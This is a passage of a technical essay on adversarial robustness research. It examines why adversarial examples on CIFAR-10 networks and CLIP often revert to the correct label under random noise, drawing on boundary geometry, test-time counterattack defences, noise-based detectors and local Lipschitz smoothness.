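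The flat model also gives a rough prediction for DeepFool. The attack's first step lands exactly on a flat boundary, and the factor of 1.02 then carries the image past it by 2% of the distance travelled. (The ship image in the earlier example, which stopped at a logit lead of −0.02 and returned in 17% of draws, is what DeepFool would produce on that classifier.) An image that started one level from the boundary would return in about 40% of draws, and one that started eight levels away in about 3%. If the starting distances are spread evenly between zero and eight levels, the average is 20%. The measured shares were 27% on the TRADES network and 20 to 45% on the others, so the prediction is at the bottom of the range. This is reasonably close for a model with no fitted parameters, although Wu and colleagues do not report which overshoot they used.

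How far the last accepted square can move the image in the Square attack depends on the square's size. A square five pixels wide contains 75 of the 3,072 values, and the attack can shift each by up to sixteen levels, from one end of the allowed range to the other. If every shift helps, the image moves 0.085 towards or past the boundary, which is almost five standard deviations of the noise. A single pixel moves it by only 0.003. Noise should therefore correct some of Square's examples easily and fail to correct others, so it should recover a smaller share of them than of FAB's. The measurements show this on every network in the comparison.

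### A ceiling of one half

When the decision boundary is flat, random noise of any radius has at most a one-half chance of moving an adversarial example back across it. If distance from a flat boundary were the whole explanation, noise would recover at most half of each attack's adversarial examples, apart from sampling error.

We can test this with Wu and colleagues' accuracies for 23 distinct CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Their own network is a poor test case because FAB, Square and RayS worked badly on it. For instance, FAB left it 72.68% accurate, while PGD lowered its accuracy to 46.97%. The table shows seven of the 23, each named after the lead author of its paper.

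| Network | Correct images lost to FAB | Recovered share, FAB | Recovered share, RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| D. Wu (largest version) | 2,728 | 45.5% | 37.3% |
| Gowal (largest version) | 2,440 | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| H. Zhang (TRADES) | 3,136 | 50.3% | 46.0% |
| Sehwag | 3,057 | 53.0% | 45.3% |
| Wong | 3,886 | 56.1% | 48.9% |
| J. Chen | 3,303 | 59.0% | 50.3% |
| Ding | 4,109 | 60.1% | 45.7% |

RayS's shares are consistent with the ceiling of one half. They range from 37% to 50% across the 23 networks, and the two above one half exceed it by less than half a percentage point. FAB's share is above one half on 16 of the 23 networks. Some of these excesses could be due to chance, because the standard error of a share is about 0.9 percentage points with 3,000 images at even odds. But on four networks, the last three in the table and one by Engstrom and co-authors, FAB's share is between 56% and 60%,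 at least seven standard errors above the ceiling.

The way the recovered share is calculated can't explain this. When noise makes a correct label wrong, that only lowers the share. Noise can raise the share a little by correcting images near the boundary that the network misclassified before the attack. If images are spread evenly around the boundary, this adds about 0.13 percentage points of accuracy on the TRADES network, or 0.4 percentage points of recovered share. Subtracting that would bring TRADES back to the ceiling but would barely change the result for the network by Ding and co-authors. A third class near the boundary would also lower the share, because noise could then move an image from one wrong label to another.

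Clipping is harder to rule out. If a pixel is at full brightness, noise can only darken it, so after clipping the noise no longer averages to zero. The resulting drift could move the image toward the true class, though there is no obvious reason it should.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the decision boundary is flat. Suppose the mislabelled region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For an image on the edge of the region, some plane through the image has the whole region on one side, so symmetric noise moves the image out of the region at least half the time. If the points outside belong to the true class, this restores the correct label.

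Very little curvature is enough to produce the figures in the table. If the mislabelled region is a ball of radius R and the image lies on its surface, noise moves the image a distance of about 1 almost parallel to the surface, which falls away by about 1/(2R) over that distance. For a return rate of 60%, this gap has to be a quarter of a standard deviation of the noise, or 0.0046, which gives a radius of about 110. An attack can move an image at most 1.74, so a boundary with that radius would be almost flat over the range of any attack. But noise moves the image along the boundary in thousands of directions at once, and the tiny gaps add up.

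Ford and colleagues partly tested whether the boundary is flat, but they started from clean images, which lie on the other side of it from adversarial examples. They added Gaussian noise to each image and found the standard deviation σ at which the network made errors in 1% of draws. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error should be at distance 2.33σ. For σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23, while a typical noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 5.54. For most images on most of their networks, the distance to the nearest error was close to this prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from it the most, with the nearest errors farther away than a flat boundary would imply.

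This departure means that noise around clean images causes errors more often than it would if the boundary were a single plane at that distance, as if the boundary bent towards the image or several boundaries surrounded it. FAB's excess seems to conflict with this, because it requires the boundary to bend away from the true class. The two findings may still be compatible, because Ford and colleagues studied noise around clean images that was strong enough to cause errors, while FAB's results depend on the boundary's shape at the points where FAB stops. FAB looks for the points on the boundary closest to the original image. If the mislabelled region bulges towards the image there, the tip of the bulge would be convex even if the boundary elsewhere is not.

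The excess is also larger on less robust networks. All four networks with FAB shares of 56% or more had less than 52% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas the four with more than 60% accuracy had FAB shares between 45% and 51%. Distance from the boundary can't be the only factor. The boundary's shape seems to change with robustness, though the evidence from so few networks is only suggestive.

### What happens when an attack continues

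If the distance explanation is right, a boundary-seeking attack should become much less fragile when it goes slightly further. The original version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), has a confidence parameter κ that controls this. The attack keeps the change to the image small while penalising the image until a false class leads by at least κ. With κ = 0, the attack gains nothing by going past the boundary. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) states that, on ordinarily trained networks, examples made with the default κ = 0 generally lie close to the decision boundary, and a higher κ generally puts them further away.

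In the earlier equal-weights example, where the full budget changes the logit lead by 2, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.02 in the same units. Setting κ to 0.05 would cut the return rate from 50% to under 1%. Real networks will differ, but this change would probably take an attacker little extra effort. Wu and colleagues suggest similar changes, in which Square would keep querying after its first success and FAB would keep some distance from the boundary. They report no results for either change, and wonder whether the modified FAB would succeed less often.

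Noise would still restore some images if the attack always went as far past the boundary as it could, but perhaps not many. The attack lacks room for the extra quarter of a level only when the boundary is almost eight levels away. If the boundary distances of the images that AutoAttack can defeat were spread evenly from zero to eight levels, noise would restore only about 0.4% of those images after such an attack. On the TRADES network this would be about 13 images, whereas the measured gain after AutoAttack was 142.

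So noise does about ten times better against AutoAttack than the flat model predicts, even though it still recovers only 4% of the lost accuracy. One plausible reason is that the images' distances from the boundary are not evenly spread. Adversarial training pushes the boundary away from each image until the attack budget no longer reaches it, which may leave many images for which the attack only just succeeds. The attack also may not get as far past the real boundary as it could past a flat one. Both possibilities are consistent with the distance explanation, but either would mean that an attack's stopping rule is not enough to predict how much of the lost accuracy noise recovers.

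The Carlini-Wagner results are harder to explain. Wu and colleagues' version of the attack searches the same ball as PGD and keeps increasing the false class's lead after it succeeds, so it should finish well past the boundary. Yet noise recovered 14% of the accuracy that Carlini-Wagner removed from the TRADES network, compared with 1% for PGD and 4% for APGD-T, which also works on logits. The gap between Carlini-Wagner and APGD-T appears on all 23 networks.

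Wu and colleagues suggest that Carlini-Wagner is strong because it directly raises a false logit, and that it loses this advantage when something perturbs the false class. In its untargeted form, the loss behind APGD-T divides the false class's lead over the true class by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Take an image with logits of 2 for ship (the true class), 3 for truck and 0 for bird. The Carlini-Wagner objective is truck's lead of 1, and it rises to 2 whether the attack raises truck by one or lowers ship by one. The APGD loss starts at 0.33 and rises to 0.5 if truck goes up by one, but to 0.67 if ship goes down by one. It therefore favours suppressing the true class, which may make noise less able to restore the correct prediction.

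However, this can't be the full answer, because cross-entropy rises by almost the same amount either way. In the same example, it rises from 1.35 to 2.14 if truck goes up and to 2.17 if ship goes down. PGD maximises cross-entropy, and its examples are the least fragile by this measure.

The cause could also be an implementation detail. Wu and colleagues give the number of steps and the step size for PGD but not for Carlini-Wagner. If their Carlini-Wagner implementation returned the first successful image, or kept the original attack's penalty with κ near zero, its examples would be closer to the boundary than the stated objective implies. To settle this, one could search along the line from each adversarial example back to the original image for the point where the label changes, and compare how far past that point each attack had gone. If Carlini-Wagner's examples were as far past the boundary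 as PGD's, their greater fragility would have to come from how the logits behave around them.

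## The same test on models trained without adversarial examples

Wu and colleagues presented the effect of noise as a property of adversarially trained networks. They also tested one ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, which serves as a control because any behavior it shares with the adversarially trained networks can't come from adversarial training. It labels 94.78% of clean images correctly, and every attack at 8/255 lowers its accuracy to below 1%. The last column below gives the range across the seventeen adversarially trained networks discussed earlier, including TRADES.

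| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy after attack and noise | Recovered share | Recovered share with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% | 0 to 2% |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 1.20% | 1% | 3 to 7% |
| C&W | 0.00% | 15.97% | 17% | 13 to 17% |
| Square | 0.39% | 56.41% | 59% | 31 to 38% |
| DeepFool | 0.83% | 74.57% | 78% | 20 to 45% |
| RayS | 0.04% | 79.15% | 84% | 39 to 50% |
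| FAB | 0.04% | 84.37% | 89% | 46 to 60% |

Adversarial examples are therefore also fragile on networks trained without them, and those from the four attacks that stop at or near the decision boundary are much more fragile there. The shares understate the effect a little, because noise lowers this network's accuracy on clean images by 3.46 points, compared with less than half a point for the adversarially trained networks. With noise added, the network correctly classifies 91.32% of clean images and 84.37% of FAB examples.

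After PGD, by contrast, noise restored no labels. A budget of eight levels is far more than PGD needs to fool an ordinary network. If the boundary lies one level from the clean image, PGD can go up to seven levels past it, which in the flat-boundary model is more than eighty standard deviations of the noise.

AutoAttack's share is also lower here, at 1%, than the 3 to 7% on the adversarially trained networks. This supports one explanation for the higher share on those networks, which is that adversarial training leaves many images for which the attack only just succeeds. An ordinary network should have few such images.

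Noise recovers 17% of the accuracy that C&W removed but only 1% of what APGD-T removed, which is still odd because both attacks should finish well past the decision boundary. These models weren't adversarially trained, so adversarial training can't explain the gap. That makes it more likely that this implementation of C&W stopped early.

### Return rates above one half

Some adversarially trained networks exceeded the flat-boundary limit of 50% by up to ten percentage points. On the ordinary network, all four boundary-seeking attacks exceed it, FAB by 39 points. With about 9,400 images per attack, chance could account for only about one point. DeepFool overshoots by 2% of the distance travelled, and the boundary is closer here, so its overshoot should be smaller. A smaller overshoot can only raise the flat model's prediction towards 50%, but the measured share for DeepFool is 78%.

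Noise doesn't undo FAB's attack on an ordinary network simply by being larger than the small change FAB makes. In a linear classifier, noise scatters the logit lead around the value the attack left, so a point on the boundary returns to the correct class in half of draws, however strong the noise is. Size also can't explain the recovery from Square, which moves almost every pixel value by the full eight levels, twice the average movement under the noise. Noise still recovers 59% of the accuracy that Square removed.

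A mislabelled region that bulges outwards can again explain the excess. For a ball of radius R with the image on its surface, noise u takes the image out with probability

$$\Pr(\text{return}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\|u\|^2}{2R\,s}\right)$$

where ‖u‖ is the length of the noise vector, about 1, and s is the standard deviation of its movement in any one direction, about 0.018. A return rate of 89% needs a radius of about 23, and RayS's 84% needs about 29. The same calculation gave about 110 for a 60% return rate, roughly the highest among the adversarially trained networks. The ordinary network's boundary would then be about five times as sharply curved at the points FAB finds.

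The return rate determines only the total curvature, summed over the 3,071 directions along the boundary. The same total could come from a radius of 23 in every direction, or from a radius of about 0.7 in a hundred directions with the rest flat. The calculation also assumes that an image leaving the region always lands in the true class. Measuring the curvature directly at FAB's end points would give better evidence.

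### What noise finds around clean images

A bulging region seems to conflict with the nearly flat boundaries that Ford and colleagues found around clean images on ordinary networks. They also compared their networks with a limit set by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, where μ is below one half and the noise has standard deviation σ, then at least half of the copies lie within a distance of $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, whatever the shape of the mislabelled region. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, and the five networks they tested came close to it.

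A ball of radius 23 could hardly produce the observed errors. With σ = 0.1, its surface would curve away from its tangent plane by about 0.67 over the length of the noise vector. That is nearly seven standard deviations, so noise would almost never enter the ball. FAB and random noise therefore probably find different parts of the mislabelled space.

One of Ford and colleagues' examples fits this reading, though it is only a single image. With σ = 0.08, noise made an ImageNet network label a picture of a panda "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. If the boundary were flat, it would be 0.246 away, and a targeted attack found a "poodle" at 0.189, reasonably close to that. But an untargeted attack found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. If that boundary were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would be on the indri side. Unless the network really labels that many of them "indri",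 the boundary must curve away from the panda, as FAB's return rates would suggest.

Estimates of the distance to the nearest error can also be too large. For each CIFAR-10 image, *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* uses the size of the smallest successful change found along an attack's direction. For about 41% of the vulnerable test images, at least one of 2,000 random changes up to ten times that size fooled the network. With a flat boundary at the recorded distance, this would happen for about 0.003% of them. The boundary may curve around these images, or it may just be closer than recorded. A flat boundary at 63% of the recorded distance would be enough to explain the 41%, and a search in one direction could easily overestimate the distance by that much.

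### CLIP and "false stability"

CLIP is a model trained on 400 million images paired with text. Its image encoder turns an image into a vector, called an embedding, and its text encoder does the same for phrases such as "a photo of a ship". To classify an image, CLIP picks the phrase whose embedding is closest in direction to the image's embedding. The original model had no adversarial training.

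Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, claim that adversarial images on CLIP are more stable under weak noise than clean images, and they contrast this with the finding of Wu and colleagues. For an image x, noise n and image encoder f, they measured how far the embedding moves relative to its length:

$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+n) - f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

Xing and colleagues averaged τ over 100 images from each of 16 datasets, before and after a PGD attack with a budget of 1/255. Noise with a radius of 1/255 or 4/255 moved the embeddings of the attacked images unusually little, a behaviour the researchers call "false stability". Stronger noise moved the embeddings disproportionately far.

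There is little real contradiction with Wu and colleagues. PGD's examples were also the ones that noise never corrected on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and Xing and colleagues did not measure τ for FAB or RayS. τ also doesn't measure whether the label changes. An image beside the boundary can change label after a tiny movement of its embedding, while the embedding of an image far past the boundary can move a long way without correcting the label.

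Their accuracy figures for PGD agree with those for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. PGD at 1/255 reduced CLIP's average accuracy from 61.51% to 2.70%, and noise four times as strong (4/255) raised it only to 3.86%, recovering 2% of the lost accuracy. Noise also recovered 2% after a ten-step C&W attack, which is another reason to suspect that the 17% recovered on CIFAR-10 reflects how Wu and colleagues ran C&W.

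Xing and colleagues' theoretical explanation is less convincing than their measurement. For weak noise, the embedding moves by approximately Jn, where J is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives. They argue that PGD moves the image in the direction to which the loss is most sensitive, and that random noise has only a tiny component in that direction. But noise has an equally tiny component in any given direction around a clean image. For uniform noise of radius ε,

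$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Jn\|^2 = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2$$

so false stability requires the derivatives to be smaller overall at the adversarial image. Nothing in the argument shows that following the steepest direction leads to such a place.

*Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) confirmed the effect itself. Averaged over eight datasets, weak noise moved adversarial images slightly less than clean ones, but stronger noise moved them more, and by a much larger margin. The reversal also occurred with Gaussian noise, with changes of colour and geometry, and with attack budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Uniform noise of 48/255 restored a substantial share of the labels that a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255 had changed, whereas noise of 4/255 restored almost none.

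Malik and colleagues interpret this to mean that adversarial images sit in small, fragile regions that weak noise can't move them out of. The ball model gives the same pattern. Strengthening the noise from 4/255 to 48/255 moves the image 12 times as far in any one direction, but the ball's surface falls away 144 times as much. An image well inside the ball can therefore go from almost never escaping to escaping nearly every time.

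Shifting the image slightly can also undo PGD attacks. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shifts the image by up to three pixels in each direction, realigns the network's internal features for all 49 copies, and averages them. On an ImageNet network that PGD at 4/255 had reduced to about 4% accuracy, this recovered 55.8% of the lost accuracy. On the TRADES network for CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 55.16% to 57.87%, recovering 9% of the lost accuracy. The comparison is rough because the datasets and budgets differ, but it suggests that PGD's examples on ordinary networks withstand only weak noise.

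### The counterattack

Xing and colleagues used false stability to build a defence, the test-time counterattack, which needs neither a label nor any further training.

1. Add uniform noise of radius 4/255 to the incoming image and compute τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, treat the image as normal and classify the noisy version.
3. Otherwise, run PGD for a few steps to push the embedding as far as possible from where it started, keeping the change within 4/255.
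4. Average the perturbations from all the steps, giving later ones more weight, and classify the result.

With two steps, the counterattack raised CLIP's average accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255 from 2.70% to 39.17%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.51% to 59.75%. Against attacks with a budget of 4/255, a five-step counterattack raised accuracy from 0.09% to 20.63%. Average clean accuracy fell further, to 55.99%, and clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.69% to 34.00%.

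*ATAC* (2025) objects that the defence only moves the embedding away from a position that may be wrong, so the image may leave the adversarial region without moving towards the correct class.

Later evaluations differ on how well the counterattack works. In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, Kim and Um (2026) proposed a successor and tested the original with 100-step PGD at 4/255, where its accuracy averaged 6.8% over ten datasets. Nine of these datasets also appear in Xing and colleagues' results for ten-step PGD at the same budget, where the average is 16.7%. The longer attack may explain the lower accuracy, but Kim and Um also used the released code's default settings, which may not include the five counterattack steps that Xing and colleagues chose for this budget.

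Malik and colleagues report much better results for the same defence, with the same attack and budget. The mean of its clean and adversarial accuracy was 65.7% over their eight datasets, so adversarial accuracy must have averaged above 31% even if clean accuracy was perfect. Kim and Um found lower adversarial accuracy than that on all ten of their datasets. The version of CLIP and the settings of the counterattack probably matter a lot. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reports 35.8% on ImageNet and 18.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 38.41% and 28.75% in the original experiments at 1/255, although it starts from a more accurate CLIP.

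In all of these tests the attacker ignores the counterattack. Xing and colleagues describe an attack that accounts for it but give no results. Kim and Um designed an attack against their own defence, and it reduced the original counterattack to 2.4%.

### Noise as a detector

Noise affects clean and adversarial images differently, so a defender can also use it to detect attacks. The simplest detector would flag any image whose label changes under noise. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it would catch at least 84% of FAB's examples while flagging at least 3.5% of clean images. It might miss most of PGD's examples, since noise returned none of them to the true label, but it would catch any that changed from one wrong label to another.

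The counterattack contains the opposite kind of detector, which flags an image as suspicious when its embedding moves too little. Xing and colleagues varied the threshold on τ for the attack at 1/255, and the averages show how well it separates the two groups.

| Threshold on τ | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.56% | 61.63% |
| 0.1 | 18.14% | 61.46% |
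| 0.2 | 39.17% | 59.75% |
| 0.3 | 43.89% | 54.18% |
| 0.4 | 44.52% | 47.75% |

Up to a threshold of 0.2, the detector sends many attacked images to the counterattack with little loss of accuracy on clean ones. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 raises accuracy on attacked images by about five points but lowers it on clean images by twelve. These figures are averages, and the results vary widely between datasets. At 0.2, clean accuracy on ImageNet is already down by ten points.

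Malik and colleagues reversed the test by adding strong noise and applying a defence only if the embedding moves a long way. Using this detector before the counterattack raised the mean of clean and adversarial accuracy from 65.7% to 71.4% on their eight datasets, and from 56.1% to 66.2% on ImageNet and four of its variants. With plain noise of 48/255 as the defence, the detector raised the mean from 63.0% to 66.6% on the eight datasets. Most of the benefit should come from not applying the defence to clean images.

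Neither detector transfers well to adversarially trained models. Malik and colleagues found that the difference between clean and adversarial images largely disappears on adversarially trained versions of CLIP. Xing and colleagues found that such training makes the image encoder orders of magnitude less sensitive to noise, so they computed τ with the original encoder even when defending an adversarially trained one. The counterattack then added only 2.5 and 2.1 points of accuracy at 1/255 on the two versions trained with labels, but 13.9 points on a third version that was trained without labels and is more sensitive to noise.

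## Local Lipschitzness and the claim that the true class is smoother

Adversarial training made CLIP's image encoder much less sensitive to noise, and the second explanation for fragile misclassifications starts from this reduced sensitivity. Wu and colleagues argue that adversarial training smooths the network's response more for the true class than for the false ones. Disturbing an adversarial example would then weaken the response for the false class more, and the network would predict the true class again. Whether this explanation is right depends on which quantity is supposed to be smooth.

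### The local Lipschitz constant

The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. For a function h that turns an image into a single number, such as one class's logit, the local Lipschitz constant at an image x with radius r is

$$L_h(x,r) = \max_{0<\|x'-x\|_\infty\le r}\frac{|h(x')-h(x)|}{\|x'-x\|_\infty}$$

The local Lipschitz constant at x is the largest change in h per unit of change in the image, among all images within r of x. The global constant is the largest such ratio for any two images, so one steep region anywhere makes it large, even if h is nearly flat around every photograph.

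In the running example, an attacker uses the full budget of 8/255, or 0.031, to lower the ship logit from 3 to 2 and raise the truck logit from 2 to 3. Each logit changes by 1, so each ratio is 1/0.031, or about 32. If another change of size 2/255 lowers the ship logit by 0.4, the ratio for that change is 51, so the ship logit's local constant is at least 51.

Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier's label can't have a Lipschitz constant, because it jumps at the decision boundary. The logits that determine the label can have one. If every logit has a constant of at most L within distance r of x and the top class leads by m, no change smaller than m/(2L) can alter the label, provided m/(2L) is at most r. This is because the top logit can fall by at most L per unit of change, while another can rise by at most L. With a lead of 1, the ship label is safe up to 1/64, or four levels, if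 the constants are 32, but only up to two and a half levels if they are 51.

The guarantee also applies to wrong labels. Brau and colleagues note that it shows a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If truck leads by 1 at an adversarial example and the Lipschitz constants there are 32, noise of less than four levels cannot restore the ship label. So if the leads stay the same, a network that is smoother for every class has adversarial examples that are harder to undo, and smoothness can explain their fragility only if it differs between classes.

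### Logits, leads and losses

The label depends on the margin between the true class's logit and the largest other logit, $g = z_y - z_j$. The Lipschitz constants of the two logits limit the margin's constant but don't determine it. If both logits have a constant of 32, the margin's constant is zero when they always change by the same amount in the same direction, and 64 when they always change by equal and opposite amounts.

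Each class k has its own cross-entropy loss, $\ell_k = -\log p_k$. With only two classes, y and j, both probabilities depend on g alone, and the gradients of the two losses are

$$\nabla \ell_y = -p_j\,\nabla g, \qquad \nabla \ell_j = p_y\,\nabla g$$

The less probable class therefore always has the steeper loss. This is the false class if the image is classified correctly and the true class if it is misclassified. If truck leads ship by 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 (ignoring bird), so the loss of the true class, ship, is 2.7 times as steep as the loss of truck.

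This follows from the softmax function, regardless of how the network was trained. If an ordinary network's ship logit exceeds its truck logit by 10 on a ship image, its truck loss is about 22,000 times as steep as its ship loss at that image. A flatter loss for the true class on clean images is therefore no evidence that adversarial training flattened it. With two classes, the difference disappears if we compare probabilities instead of losses, because the probabilities sum to one and so are always equally steep.

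Wu and colleagues refer to both a smoother "loss surface" and smaller local Lipschitzness, but don't say which output they mean. They illustrate the claim by plotting the losses around one adversarial example, where the false class's loss is much steeper than the true class's. Under the two-class formula, the true class's loss is steeper at a misclassified point. The plot may still be accurate, because the network has ten classes and the plot covers a neighbourhood instead of a single point, but one example can't establish a general rule.

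### Why estimates are usually too low

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) note in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for networks with two layers. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers quickly gives an upper bound on the global constant, but Brau and colleagues describe this bound as overly pessimistic. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2 for straight-line distances, so the bound is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

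In practice, researchers search for a bad neighbour, much as PGD searches for an adversarial example. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, estimate

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}$$

where f gives the network's outputs for all classes and the numerator adds up the absolute changes. They take ten gradient steps, each a fifth of the radius long, to increase the ratio, and average the result over the n test images.

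The true local Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the ratio for any neighbour the search tries. The estimate is therefore a lower bound, and a poor search makes a network look smoother than it is. Similarly, robust accuracy measured under one attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

Random sampling is a particularly poor way to search for the worst change. In the earlier equal-weights example, the worst change equals 96 standard deviations of the noise, but the best of 10,000 random draws would reach only about four standard deviations, giving an estimate about 1/24 of the true constant. Khan and colleagues penalise large ratios during training, using one noisy neighbour of each training image at a time, and concede that the network's constant will be higher than the target.

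Comparing two classes adds a further problem, because the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the actual difference. The estimated gap between the true and false class can therefore be too large or too small. If the search works better for one class, that class will look steeper.

### What adversarial training does to smoothness

Yang and colleagues measured networks trained with several methods on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.031. Gradient regularisation penalises steep gradients of the loss, and local linearisation penalises the difference between the loss and a straight-line prediction of it.

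| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD | Estimated constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.71 |
| Local linearisation | 91.44% | 22.05% | 94.68 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.53 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.23 |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 28.01 |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 85.55% | 46.63% | 22.42 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.05 |

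The finding that adversarial training lowers a classifier's local Lipschitz constant is well supported. Adversarial training reduced the constant to about a sixteenth of its value under ordinary training, and the strongest version of TRADES halved it again. On a subset of ImageNet, the constant fell from about 32,000 to 288. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) also found smaller constants for adversarial than for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using twenty search steps at 8/255.

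The link between smoothness and robustness is weaker. Gradient regularisation produced nearly the same constant as adversarial training, but only half the accuracy under attack. On the ImageNet subset, TRADES with a weight of 1 had a constant seven times that of adversarial training, yet its accuracy under attack was only about two points lower. This is partly because robustness also depends on the lead, and a network can be smooth simply because all its leads are small.

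Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, examined a different kind of smoothness. They measured how far the true class's loss departs from the prediction of its gradient:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{T}\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|$$

This error was around 10 on CIFAR-10 networks trained with one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 on those trained with four or more. The networks trained with one or two steps have a jagged loss that misleads gradient-based searches, which would also make estimates of their Lipschitz constants too low.

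A loss can be linear and still steep, so a small γ alone doesn't make a network robust. Qin and colleagues prove that the change in loss is at most γ plus the change predicted by the gradient. Their training method, the local linearisation in the table, penalises both terms. The table probably understates how well this method can work. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 52.81% accuracy under a strong attack, while the version trained by Yang and colleagues, who were not trying to get the best performance out of each method, kept 22.05% under PGD.

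More recent work has enforced smoothness without adversarial examples. Khan and colleagues combined their noise-based penalty with a classifier that compares an image to one typical example of each class. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this classifier kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.2, while networks trained without the penalty failed almost completely. They call this robustness empirical because sampling doesn't guarantee it.

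None of these measurements compares the true class with the false ones. Yang and colleagues added up the changes in all the outputs, and Qin and colleagues measured only the true class's loss. Both also searched around clean images, but the argument about fragility has to hold around adversarial examples.

### The argument, step by step

The argument of Wu and colleagues has three steps.

1. Adversarial training teaches the network to keep the true label throughout a small neighbourhood of each image, so it makes the true class smoother there than the false classes.
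2. This difference persists at adversarial examples, because they lie close to the clean images.
3. A disturbance of equal size therefore does more damage to the false class, and the true class can regain the lead.

The paper uses the claim that the true class is smoother mainly to justify its computed defence, which raises the losses of all classes at once. Its simple linear model assumes that the false class is steeper, so the model illustrates the argument without testing it.

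The first step is plausible for training images, but the evidence is weaker for test images, on which researchers measure fragility. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network was about 93% accurate under PGD on its training images but 43.5% accurate on test images, so much of whatever protection the true class receives doesn't carry over to new images. Qin and colleagues measured γ only on training images.

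Moreover, attacks succeed only on images where that protection failed. When another class has a higher probability than the true one, the true class's probability is below one half and its loss is above 0.69. If the clean image had a loss of 0.05, the attack raised it by at least 0.64 within a distance of 0.031, so the true class's loss has a local Lipschitz constant of at least 20 around that image. The loss may be flatter around the average image, but fragility concerns only the images on which an attack succeeded.

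Wu and colleagues ran their analytical experiments on a network trained with TRADES. The attack in TRADES training ignores the true label, so it isn't obvious that this training would smooth the true class in particular.

The second step has a problem because practically every noisy copy lies outside the neighbourhood used in training. Training covers images within eight levels of the original, and Square's examples are already eight levels away at almost every pixel value. Noise of the same radius pushes about half of those thousands of values further out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that images far from the clean one lose the protection, which is why they limit the defensive radius, but they don't measure how quickly the protection fades.

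### The gap on recovered and harmed images

To test the argument, Wu and colleagues applied their computed defence to adversarial examples, estimated the Lipschitz constants of the false and true classes, and subtracted the true class's constant from the false class's. The difference was generally positive on images that the defence recovered, meaning that the false class was steeper, and generally negative on the smaller number of images whose correct label the defence spoiled.

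They take both results as confirmation, but sorting the images by outcome could produce this pattern even if adversarial training favoured no class. Suppose a perturbation lowers both the ship and truck logits on an image where truck leads. Ship can only regain the lead if truck's logit falls further, so every recovered image will show a larger change for truck. For the same reason, every spoiled image will show a larger change for ship.

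The same can happen with losses. In the two-class case, suppose truck leads by 0.5 and the defence leaves ship, the true class, leading by 2. The loss for ship falls by 0.85, and the loss for truck rises by 1.65. For a spoiled image that goes from a ship lead of 0.5 to a truck lead of 2, the loss for ship rises by 1.65 and the loss for truck falls by 0.85. When the defence reverses the lead and the new lead is larger than the old one, the loss changes more for the class that ends up behind.

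Wu and colleagues don't give the formula for their approximate constant, so it is unclear how far this objection applies. If they compared outputs before and after the defence, the result may follow entirely from the sorting. If they used the gradients of the losses at the adversarial example, the two-class formula predicts the opposite sign for both groups, and their finding would be evidence for a difference between classes. Results for the images that stayed misclassified would help, because if the argument is right, the gap for those images should be smaller or negative before the defence is applied.

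### The re-attack test

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues started with PGD's output for the 8,492 test images that the TRADES network had labelled correctly. They attacked each of these outputs again, this time trying to change whatever label the network now gave it. This avoids sorting images by what the defence did to them.

| After the first attack | Images | Label changed by the second attack | Returned to the true label |
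|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 2,908 | 2,889 (99%) | 1,928 (66%) |
| Right label | 5,584 | 2,551 (46%) | – |

Wrong predictions were far easier to change than correct ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the false classes are more vulnerable because adversarial training did not protect them.

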